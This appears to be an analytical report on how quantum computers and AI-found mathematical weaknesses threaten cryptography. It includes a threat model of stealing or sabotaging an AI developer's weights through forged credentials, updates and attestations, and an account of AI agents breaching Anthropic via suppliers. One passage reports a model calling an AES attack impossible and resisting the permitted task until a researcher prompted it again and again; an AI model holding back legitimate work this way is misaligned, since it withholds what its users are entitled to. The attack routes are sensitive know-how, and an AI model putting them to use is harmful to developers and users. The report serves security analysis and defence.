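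Part of Kalai's argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Kalai models small, noisy quantum devices mathematically and concludes that they are computationally too weak to outperform ordinary computers. Kalai also thinks that making high-quality logical qubits is harder than outperforming ordinary computers, so these devices could not do that either. Engineers would therefore never reach the low error rates needed to build anything larger. Separately, Kalai predicts that errors in entangled qubits, whose states are linked, will tend to occur together, and error-correcting codes handle such errors badly.

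Defenders of quantum computing reply that nothing in known physics makes noise behave this way. Aaronson has long argued that if some principle ruled out large quantum computers, finding it would be a more important scientific discovery than building one. Experiments have also weakened Kalai's case. On Willow, the logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. Cain and colleagues cite a neutral-atom system that had an error rate of half the threshold and performed operations on logical qubits as well as storing them.

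These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that devices cannot get below the threshold. They do not rule out a new source of correlated errors in machines a thousand times larger, and the hourly bursts at Google show that correlated errors do occur. But a burst every hour looks more like a fault that engineers can find and fix than a physical limit. Someone who has to protect data for ten or twenty years should not rely on Kalai being right.

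### What AI has contributed so far

The feedback claim, that AI will bring large quantum computers closer, already holds for theoretical work. The Oratomic design depended on algorithms that a language-model tool had greatly improved. Babbush and colleagues also note that AI has sped up the search for better error-correcting codes.

AI has also reduced the resources needed for the attack itself. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open challenge to use automated research to improve the most resource-intensive step in the attack on elliptic curves, the same step that Google's zero-knowledge proof covers. One resulting circuit for this step uses 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, fewer of both than Google had reported. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects count resources differently, and the challenge's score ignores how many gates can run at once, which affects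 the running time. Still, the result suggests that withholding the circuits kept comparable ones out of public view for only about six months.

AI can also check such work. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents formalised the attacks on RSA-2048 and a standard 256-bit elliptic curve in Lean, including the attacks' logical qubit counts, gate counts and success probabilities. Formalisation makes mistakes in the logical part of an estimate less likely, but it does not help with the assumptions about physical hardware, which are more doubtful.

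AI may also help run the quantum computers themselves. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaQubit, a neural network that decodes errors. On data from one of Google's processors, it made about 6 percent fewer mistakes than the most accurate conventional decoder and 30 percent fewer than a faster one, but it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. Google researchers have also used reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, to adjust a processor's controls while it runs error correction. This could be valuable for codebreaking, because a processor's settings drift and a run of many hours cannot stop for recalibration.

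Better theory has limited room to reduce the number of qubits further. The attack on a 256-bit curve needs around 1,200 logical qubits, each of which needs at least one physical qubit, and the Oratomic design already uses fewer than ten physical qubits in total per logical qubit. Cain and colleagues think that better codes might halve the number again, but that much larger savings would need more compact algorithms or more accurate hardware. Running time has more room to improve. They expect that better methods could make their fastest designs more than ten times faster, and that faster readout and movement of the atoms could help even more.

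Most of the remaining work is in the laboratory. In current neutral-atom experiments, for example, the laser that performs operations on pairs of atoms does useful work only 0.1 percent of the time. Cain and colleagues suggest sweeping the beam across the array so it could serve up to a thousand times as many atoms. An AI system might design the optics or find a better sweep pattern, but a team would still have to build the equipment and fix what goes wrong. There is much less published evidence that AI has sped up this laboratory work than that it has improved the codes and circuits.

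## What a codebreaking machine would expose at an AI developer

Suppose a hostile state has solved the remaining engineering problems and owns a quantum computer that can break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 18 minutes, as in Google's faster design, and RSA keys more slowly. Its target is a leading AI developer that still relies on both methods. The state still could not read everything the developer owns, because some of the protections use symmetric cryptography, which Shor's algorithm does not break. Many of the best ways into an AI developer also don't involve breaking cryptography.

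### Assets and controls, one by one

| Asset or control | Usual cryptography | Does Shor's algorithm apply? | What the attacker gains | Do recordings made today help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | AES | No, unless RSA or elliptic curves protect the AES key | Usually nothing | Rarely |
| Weights in transit | Elliptic-curve key exchange, then AES | Yes, to the key exchange | A copy of the model | Yes |
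| User conversations in transit | Elliptic-curve key exchange, then AES | Yes, to the key exchange | The text of selected conversations | Yes |
| Staff logins | Elliptic-curve signatures from hardware keys | Yes | Access as that employee | No |
| Machine credentials | Certificates and tokens with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Yes | Access as a trusted program or server | No |
| Software and firmware updates | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Yes | Malicious code that machines accept as genuine | No |
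| Chip attestations | Elliptic-curve signatures | Yes | An untrustworthy machine that passes as a secure one | No |

Weights in storage are the safest item. Developers normally encrypt large files with AES, and a quantum search for an AES key is impractical. A key-management service usually protects the AES key and releases it only to authorised programs. If the service encrypts that key with another AES key, Shor's algorithm can't recover it. But some systems use RSA to back up keys or pass them between services, and a thief who had copied both the encrypted weights and an RSA-encrypted copy of their key could use Shor's algorithm to recover the key and decrypt the weights. A server also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so an attacker who controls the server at that point can copy them without breaking any encryption.

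Weights are more exposed when developers copy them from the place where they train a model to the data centres that serve users, some of which belong to cloud companies. These transfers often use connections like the browser connection described earlier, with an elliptic-curve key exchange followed by AES. If the state recorded a transfer that used 1,000 separate connections, its machine would need 12.5 days to recover the whole model. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the file with AES before sending it, as long as the AES key doesn't travel over a connection with the same weakness.

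Conversations between users and a chatbot rely on the same kind of key exchange, but there are far more of them. Each connection normally has its own key, and a chatbot service with 100 million connections a day would produce about as many keys in 25 seconds as the machine could break in a year. The state would have to choose its targets, such as government officials, dissidents or engineers at rival companies. It might learn more from the links between a developer's data centres, where one connection can carry many people's messages.

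Many companies have staff log in with hardware keys, small devices that sign a new challenge from the login server each time, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. An attacker who calculated a device's private key from its public key could sign the challenge without the device. The attacker would first need to obtain the public key, which the login server usually does not disclose.

Programs also have to prove their identity to one another, and a single key used for this can give an attacker more access than any employee's key. A company's login system signs tokens that many of its services accept, and it often publishes the public key that the services use to check them. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group had obtained one of its signing keys, forged tokens with it and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. With a codebreaking machine,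 an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one instead of having to obtain a copy.

Software and firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) signatures are a natural target because every device that checks an update must have the public key. With the matching private key, the state could sign a malicious update that the developer's servers would accept as the manufacturer's. The state would still have to deliver the update, for example by breaking into the supplier's distribution system.

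Attestations matter most to developers with unusually strong security. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the people who run the server can't read it. Before the developer's key service releases the key to the weights, it requests an attestation, a signed statement of which program the chip is running. The chip signs with a private key certified by its manufacturer. A state that could forge this signature could pass off its own machine as a genuine secure chip, and the key service might send it the key. The memory encryption in real chips would still work, because it is symmetric. Some manufacturers use 384-bit curves for attestation, but that makes the attack only three or four times harder.

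### Old recordings and new forgeries

With the "harvest now, decrypt later" strategy, a state can start recording traffic long before it has a quantum computer. If the developer switches to a safer key exchange in 2030, the switch protects what it sends afterwards but not a conversation someone recorded in 2027.

Forgery, by contrast, requires the attacker to have the machine at the time of the attack, because a login server checks a signature when someone tries to log in. If the developer has already replaced the old signature method and its servers no longer accept it, forging those signatures won't let the attacker in. The same applies to updates and attestations, except where a manufacturer has built the old public key permanently into a chip. The developer may then have to replace the hardware, and data-centre hardware can stay in use for years.

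Old recordings can sometimes help with a new break-in as well. A recorded connection might contain a password or access key that an employee or program sent to a server. If nobody has changed that secret since, an attacker who decrypts the recording can log in. Developers should therefore change such secrets after they upgrade the encryption.

Harvesting also requires access to the traffic. Users' conversations cross networks that many companies and governments can tap, while weights may travel over private fibre between two guarded buildings. Storage is a minor obstacle. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect model weights, estimates that leading models are terabytes in size, small enough to fit on one or a few ordinary hard drives. A wiretap that only copies traffic is also hard for the developer to detect, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say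 how much of this traffic has already been stored.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organisation is moving quickly enough. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years the organisation needs to replace its cryptography, and z the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. The organisation is moving too slowly if x + y is greater than z.

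The organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption until year y. The last of that data has to stay secret until year x + y, so if the machine arrives before then, an attacker who recorded the data can read it while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a developer needs four years to replace its cryptography, and the machine arrives in nine years, near the end of 2035. These figures are guesses, as are the lifetimes of the secrets below.

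If weights are superseded after about two years, x + y is 2 + 4, or 6. If the machine arrives in nine years, the last weights sent under vulnerable encryption will have been out of date for about three years before the state can decrypt them. If the machine arrived in five years instead, weights sent in the final year of the migration would still have up to a year of value left when the state could read them.

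If private conversations stay sensitive for twenty years, x + y is 20 + 4, or 24, far more than 9. A conversation from today should stay secret until 2046, but the state could read it from the end of 2035, 11 years too early. One from the last day of the migration would be exposed 15 years too early. Even an instant migration would protect only future conversations, not those somebody has already recorded, because 20 alone is greater than 9. This is why Mosca (2015) argues in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems meant to provide long-term confidentiality should migrate sooner than others.

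For signatures, x is generally zero, because a signature only has to resist forgery when someone checks it. The developer is safe if it finishes replacing its signatures before the machine arrives. With the numbers above, it has five years to spare, but a chip with a permanent key could stay in service for another decade and use up that margin.

The two-year figure for weights is the easiest of these inputs to dispute, because a model can remain dangerous long after it loses its commercial value. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, could still do so after a better model is released. With the same y and z, any weights that have to stay secret for more than five years fail the test. Stolen weights may also reveal how the developer designed the model, as RAND points out, and its successors could still use some of those ideas.

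The value of z is also uncertain. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that an adversary's progress might not become public until it is too late. On the other hand, the inequality ignores the difficulty of recording the data and the 18 minutes it takes to break each key, so it is better for deciding which systems to upgrade first than for predicting how much data a state will read.

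### How outsiders have reached AI developers so far

The state in this example already has many other ways to attack an AI developer. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have used against real organisations. They include stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, unpatched software, poorly protected extra copies of the weights and a $180 USB cable that can let an attacker fully control a device remotely. A codebreaking machine would directly help with only a few of the 38, mainly eavesdropping and attacks on encryption or authentication.

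Programs that implement mathematically sound encryption can still have flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, among the most widely used software for encrypting internet connections. An attacker who finds such a flaw before the software's developers do may get past the encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They exploited weaknesses in other companies' software that Anthropic used for tasks such as sales, HR and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic, which had authorised this kind of testing, says they never reached customers' conversations,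 source code or model weights.

The 12 hours also do not include the days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral succeeded only after turning to the suppliers' software. The companies disagree about how serious the result was, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. He describes the risk from connected third-party applications as a common and difficult problem, but one that Anthropic could have handled better, according to a Chinese-language account of the *Post*'s story (凤凰网, 2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*).

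Suppliers were also the weak point when unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies, and Mercor's breach to one at the software supplier LiteLLM. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

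However, a rival can learn a lot from a model just by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one, which can pass on many of the better model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. This requires only access to the model's answers, which developers sell. In April 2026 the White House's science office found that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

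### How much a codebreaking machine would add

A codebreaking machine would probably be of little help in stealing weights at today's level of security. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. A state advanced enough to build the machine would very likely also have skilled hackers and spies, and could probably get a particular developer's weights without a quantum computer if it wanted them badly enough.

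Breaking an AI developer's keys would also take machine time that the state could otherwise use on foreign military or diplomatic traffic, which it might have no other way to read.

But counting routes understates the damage, because a codebreaking machine could defeat several layers of security at once. Good security uses several layers so that a single failure is not enough to let an attacker in. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four independent layers, its chance of getting through all four is one in 10,000. Suppose the layers are the remote-access connection, staff logins, internal server certificates and software signatures, and all four use elliptic curves. Against a codebreaking machine, they are close to a single layer, even if they come from four different suppliers.

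Repairs would also take longer. Anthropic shut off Cathedral's access on the day it detected the activity, and it could disable the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that an organisation can patch a bug or remove a corrupt insider once it finds them, but generally needs years to replace its cryptography. A developer that had not prepared could discover the attack and have no quick way to prevent another.

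A codebreaking machine would do little to weaken some defences, because they don't depend on public-key cryptography. At SL4, for example, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system where the weights are stored. At 1 megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, even for an attacker with a forged login. That gives the monitoring team time to notice the theft, provided the attacker can't lift the limit with a forged firmware update. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users would tolerate them.

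Physical separation goes further. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for running models at SL5 that divides the data centre into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. A forged signature cannot change that direction. A developer that built such a data centre would have closed many of the easier routes to its weights, so the remaining cryptography would matter more to an attacker. A codebreaking machine therefore becomes more valuable for stealing weights as the developer's other defences improve.

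A state might prefer to sabotage a rival's model rather than steal it, and forged updates would suit that purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may try to disrupt AI projects that threaten them, for instance by covertly degrading a training run. It also describes sabotage as already relatively easy, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, but forged signatures would give the attacker a quieter and perhaps more reliable option.

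The machine would help a state most with reading users' conversations. Without it, a state has to break into the developer, compromise the user's device or force someone to hand the conversations over, and each of those can fail or be discovered. Decrypting an old recording of encrypted traffic involves no contact with the developer, so the developer's monitoring has no login to flag. It can also reveal conversations that a break-in would miss, because a recording from 2027 may include ones that the user and the developer deleted years ago.

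## Weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography

No proof rules out a way to break RSA or elliptic curves fast enough on an ordinary computer. If someone found one, an attacker would no longer need a quantum computer. In July 2026, AI models weakened a proposed signature scheme. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. Since then, AI models have found a new line of attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards and, according to the US government, weaknesses in some cryptography already in use.

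Public-key methods are more exposed to this kind of discovery than symmetric ones. A public-key method needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without the private key. Only a few kinds of mathematics are known to provide this, and all of them are highly structured. A symmetric cipher such as AES only has to scramble data in a way that the key can reverse, so its designers are free to make the scrambling irregular, which leaves less structure for a new attack to exploit.

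### HAWK and AES in July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found. The attacks target the cryptographic algorithms themselves, so they would work even against software without bugs. The model had previously found bugs in several major encryption libraries, but those were programmers' mistakes, which a patch can fix.

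One of the attacks is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after two years of expert review. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify a much faster attack that runs on ordinary computers. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At one nanosecond per operation, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Real operations take longer, but the whole attack still finishes within hours.

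HAWK's designers offered HAWK-256 as a practice target for attackers, not for real use. The larger versions are still impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially with key size. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its claimed security, and its main attraction was efficiency. It has since dropped out of the competition. The attack does not apply to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or the other candidates.

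The other attack is on a version of AES-128 that scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. Researchers study such weakened versions to see how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. The victim would also first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take more than 90,000 times the age of the universe at a billion messages a second.

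Each result cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for access to its models. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several AI agents worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

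For AES, the main difficulty was getting the model to try. It first said that improving on such a well-studied cipher was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible, and that they need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its setup to call for new ideas. The researcher later sent three more substantive prompts, which mostly repeated that easy results were not the goal. Three days after that, the model had the main idea, and by the end it had written about a billion tokens, or word fragments.

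The HAWK attack is much more important than the AES attack. It ended the chances of a serious candidate, and anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. It required no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than the human reviewers had, which is worrying for any other scheme that only a few specialists have examined. The AES attack is a modest improvement on work from 2013, and nobody can run it, so people had to check the reasoning. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

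A preliminary result on LEA, another symmetric cipher, was a bigger advance. LEA is an international standard for small, low-power devices and has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still safe, but the size of the improvement suggests that AES resists attack partly because it has been studied for decades, and not only because it is symmetric. Anthropic similarly warns that many ciphers in real systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

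The July post also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use. Later press reports said that by October the US government and the AI companies were already dealing privately with a version of that question.

### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position, using a description of the grid that was chosen to make this hard.

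Describing an arbitrary grid of this kind takes a large table of numbers. A structured lattice is regular enough that one row of 256 numbers can generate a block of 256 rows. This makes keys much smaller and calculations faster, but the regularity might also help an attacker. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people why they would "dance on the ledge" when they could accept larger keys, and never getting a fully convincing answer. Aaronson says that with the new algorithm, the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

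"Hard" here is an asymptotic term that describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. The best earlier attacks took exponential time, while the new one takes quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps for a block of size n grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This growth is eventually far slower than exponential, but n may have to be very large before the new attack takes fewer steps.

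Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2 to the power of n/2 steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². When n is 256, log₂ n is 8, so the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰. The new attack becomes faster only once n passes about 6,400. When n is 65,536, the old attack takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁵¹²⁰. A theorist would rightly call the new attack an enormous improvement, but when n is 256, the size people use, it is slower by a factor of 2¹¹⁵².

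The real algorithm has the same problem. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members received the results from Anthropic two weeks before publication, used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, on assumptions that favour the attacker, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Shor's algorithm, by comparison, needs about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. The best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA are also far from practical, but they need vastly less computation than the new one.

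ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more blocks while keeping each block at n = 256. The new attack improves relative to older ones as the blocks get larger, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of blocks. Moving to a stronger version of either standard therefore does not bring it closer to the sizes at which the attack would be useful.

Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that such systems can resist quantum computers. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use ordinary computers against structured lattices and build on OpenAI's refutation of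 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much the algorithm matters. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls it completely theoretical. He even finds it reassuring, because it suggests that AI companies have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best they could do. Aaronson calls it a huge development in the study of codebreaking, though not an imminent danger, and notes that researchers very often improve the constants in a new algorithm. CIRG also expects improvements soon, but says it is unclear whether they will make attacks easier at practical sizes.

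Valsorda's argument is weaker because the companies don't publish everything they find. But routine tuning is very unlikely to close a gap this large. Closing it would probably take another new idea, and the attacker would still need a large quantum computer to use it. The result is a reason to doubt that structured lattices will stay secure for decades, but not to expect a break before quantum hardware arrives.

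### The undisclosed weaknesses: what officials and companies say

Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more serious but far less detailed warning. The NSA, which breaks codes for the US government and protects its classified systems, urged the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not say which systems (NSA, 2026).

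The agency also said, in a joint statement with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office, that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster transition the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British officials then confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects cryptography in use and also said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

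The fullest account so far is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. Each company was testing unreleased models when its researchers independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods and not in the programs that implement them, and they "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

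### What outsiders infer

Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, concludes that the discovery is probably an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. These curves include P-256 and Curve25519, which between them secure most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods. The inference has three parts:

- The government attributes the news to AI companies and mentions no progress in quantum hardware. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it, so the attack presumably works on ordinary computers.
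- The NSA's detailed advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for several other methods that mostly use groups of about 256 bits. It does not list RSA.
- For systems that cannot move to post-quantum signatures yet, the advisory accepts P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a temporary measure.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, largely agrees in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He thinks an AI system has found an algorithm roughly good enough to threaten some elliptic curves. He takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

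The second and third parts of Valsorda's argument are weaker than they look. In the passage Valsorda quotes, the NSA introduces its list as examples of methods that its guidelines do not approve. If the agency had already ruled out P-256 for classified systems, it might have repeated that rule in a hurried advisory whatever the AI companies had found. Bellovin notes that the 3,072-bit minimum for RSA is not new either. The advisory is therefore consistent with an attack on 256-bit curves, but it could have looked much the same without one.

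Some independent support comes from *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), which collects several public comments. In one, the security writer Bruce Schneier says a reliable source reported that P-256 was broken. Schneier adds that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often apply it to any attack that takes noticeably less work than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The HAWK result would count, although the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack.

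Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, says the company received a briefing. In posts that Tsai quotes, Prince calls the matter "a big deal", suggests that post-quantum standards might be better named "post-AI", and tells people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This is broader than Valsorda's reading. RSA could be affected too, or Prince could just be keeping his advice simple, since everyone has to replace both methods anyway. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand summary of newspaper reports, says that RSA-2048 was not broken.

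Others think people are reading too much into the warnings. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, calls the transition a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

These comments may be compatible with Valsorda's view, because an attack can exist in theory before anyone can afford to run it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Valsorda similarly suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe a barely practical attack that only a few organisations could pay for.

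An attack on 256-bit curves using ordinary computers is the best single explanation of the public evidence, and it is more likely than not. But much of that evidence is an interpretation of one advisory's wording, and the rest comes from anonymous sources or people who cannot say what they know.

### What nobody outside has been able to establish

As of 7 December, no official or company statement had named an algorithm. It is also unclear how much computation an attack would take, whether that amount can be reduced further, and whether anyone has tried an attack on a key of realistic size. Anthropic and OpenAI do not say whether they found the same weakness or different ones.

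NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, has added little. On 3 December it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that this sentence appears to be about the published lattice research. NIST calls the older methods only "quantum-vulnerable", a term that covers both RSA and elliptic curves and does not indicate whether the new problem involves a quantum computer.

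No one outside the intelligence agencies knows whether those agencies found these weaknesses before AI did. The NSA says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it does not publish its successes. If the weaknesses have always existed, another government might have been using them for years. No public evidence suggests this has happened or rules it out.

### The dispute over secrecy and AI research

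The US government has also tried to control further discoveries. A Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, also relying on private conversations, says it is unclear whether every company complied.

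The NSA has since proposed longer-term rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they became binding, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption software.

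Supporters of the restrictions see codebreaking as a special case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear that China could steal unfinished research from the AI companies and complete it. Pausing the research leaves less to steal. VandeHei calls this approach smart and proactive.

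Critics doubt that it can work. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. Clearances would also be a problem, because US companies employ many foreign experts. The government could classify some cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

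*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about dangerous findings while defenders prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, argues that people trust cryptographic systems because they have survived open attempts to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument is common among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument approvingly in their joint statement and said they test their models partly to give defenders time to act. At the same time, they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

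CIRG wants the companies to share their failed attacks too, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. This information would help engineers choose replacements. If a model attacks a scheme for a month without success, that is modest evidence that the scheme is sound, but outsiders can use this evidence only if the model makes the attempt and the company publishes the result.

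The NSA's role makes the dispute harder to settle, because the agency both protects US systems and breaks other countries' codes, and early knowledge of a new weakness could help it do both. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws already favours secrecy, and would prefer that NIST speak for the government and that independent cryptographers get briefings they are free to discuss. Those already briefed apparently risk losing access to further information if they speak publicly.

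Withholding the details of an attack is easier to justify than stopping the research. Replacing cryptography takes years, while an attacker could use a published method much sooner. But secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could plausibly do so. Public equivalents of Google's withheld elliptic-curve circuits appeared within about six months. A pause in American research would not slow a foreign team, and would reduce the chance that whoever finds the next weakness first will report it.

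The case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. A name would tell attackers where to look, but those who have read Valsorda's analysis are already looking at 256-bit curves. While the names are hidden, engineers have to decide which systems to replace first without knowing whether that analysis is correct.

Even the title of Anthropic's paper on its lattice algorithm was hard to keep secret. Before the paper was published, Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Such a fingerprint cannot be reversed, but anyone can test a guess against it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

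### Which threat comes first

If Valsorda is right, the first serious threat to elliptic curves is a mathematical discovery rather than a quantum computer. In Mosca's inequality, z would then be the number of years until an adversary knows the method and has enough computing power to use it. Outsiders don't know that number, and for a well-funded state it could already be zero. In that case, even secrets that need to stay safe for only a year or two would be at risk, including the weights of current models if someone has recorded them in transit over vulnerable connections.

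The range of possible attackers would also change, because only a few organisations could build a large quantum computer, but anyone with enough money can rent ordinary computers. If the attack takes an enormous amount of computing power, governments and AI companies would be best placed to run it. AI developers would then also have to protect the method and any model capable of rediscovering it.

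The cost of breaking each key would determine which keys an attacker targets. If each key cost $10 million to break, and none of the work helped with the next one, decrypting a recorded transfer of model weights that used 1,000 separate connections would cost $10 billion. Reading ordinary users' conversations would not be worth the money. But $10 million would be a low price for the key that signs a large company's login tokens or a manufacturer's firmware updates. At that price, forged signatures would therefore be a more urgent problem than old recordings. If the cost fell to $100 per key, decrypting the same transfer would cost $100,000, and bulk decryption would become realistic too.

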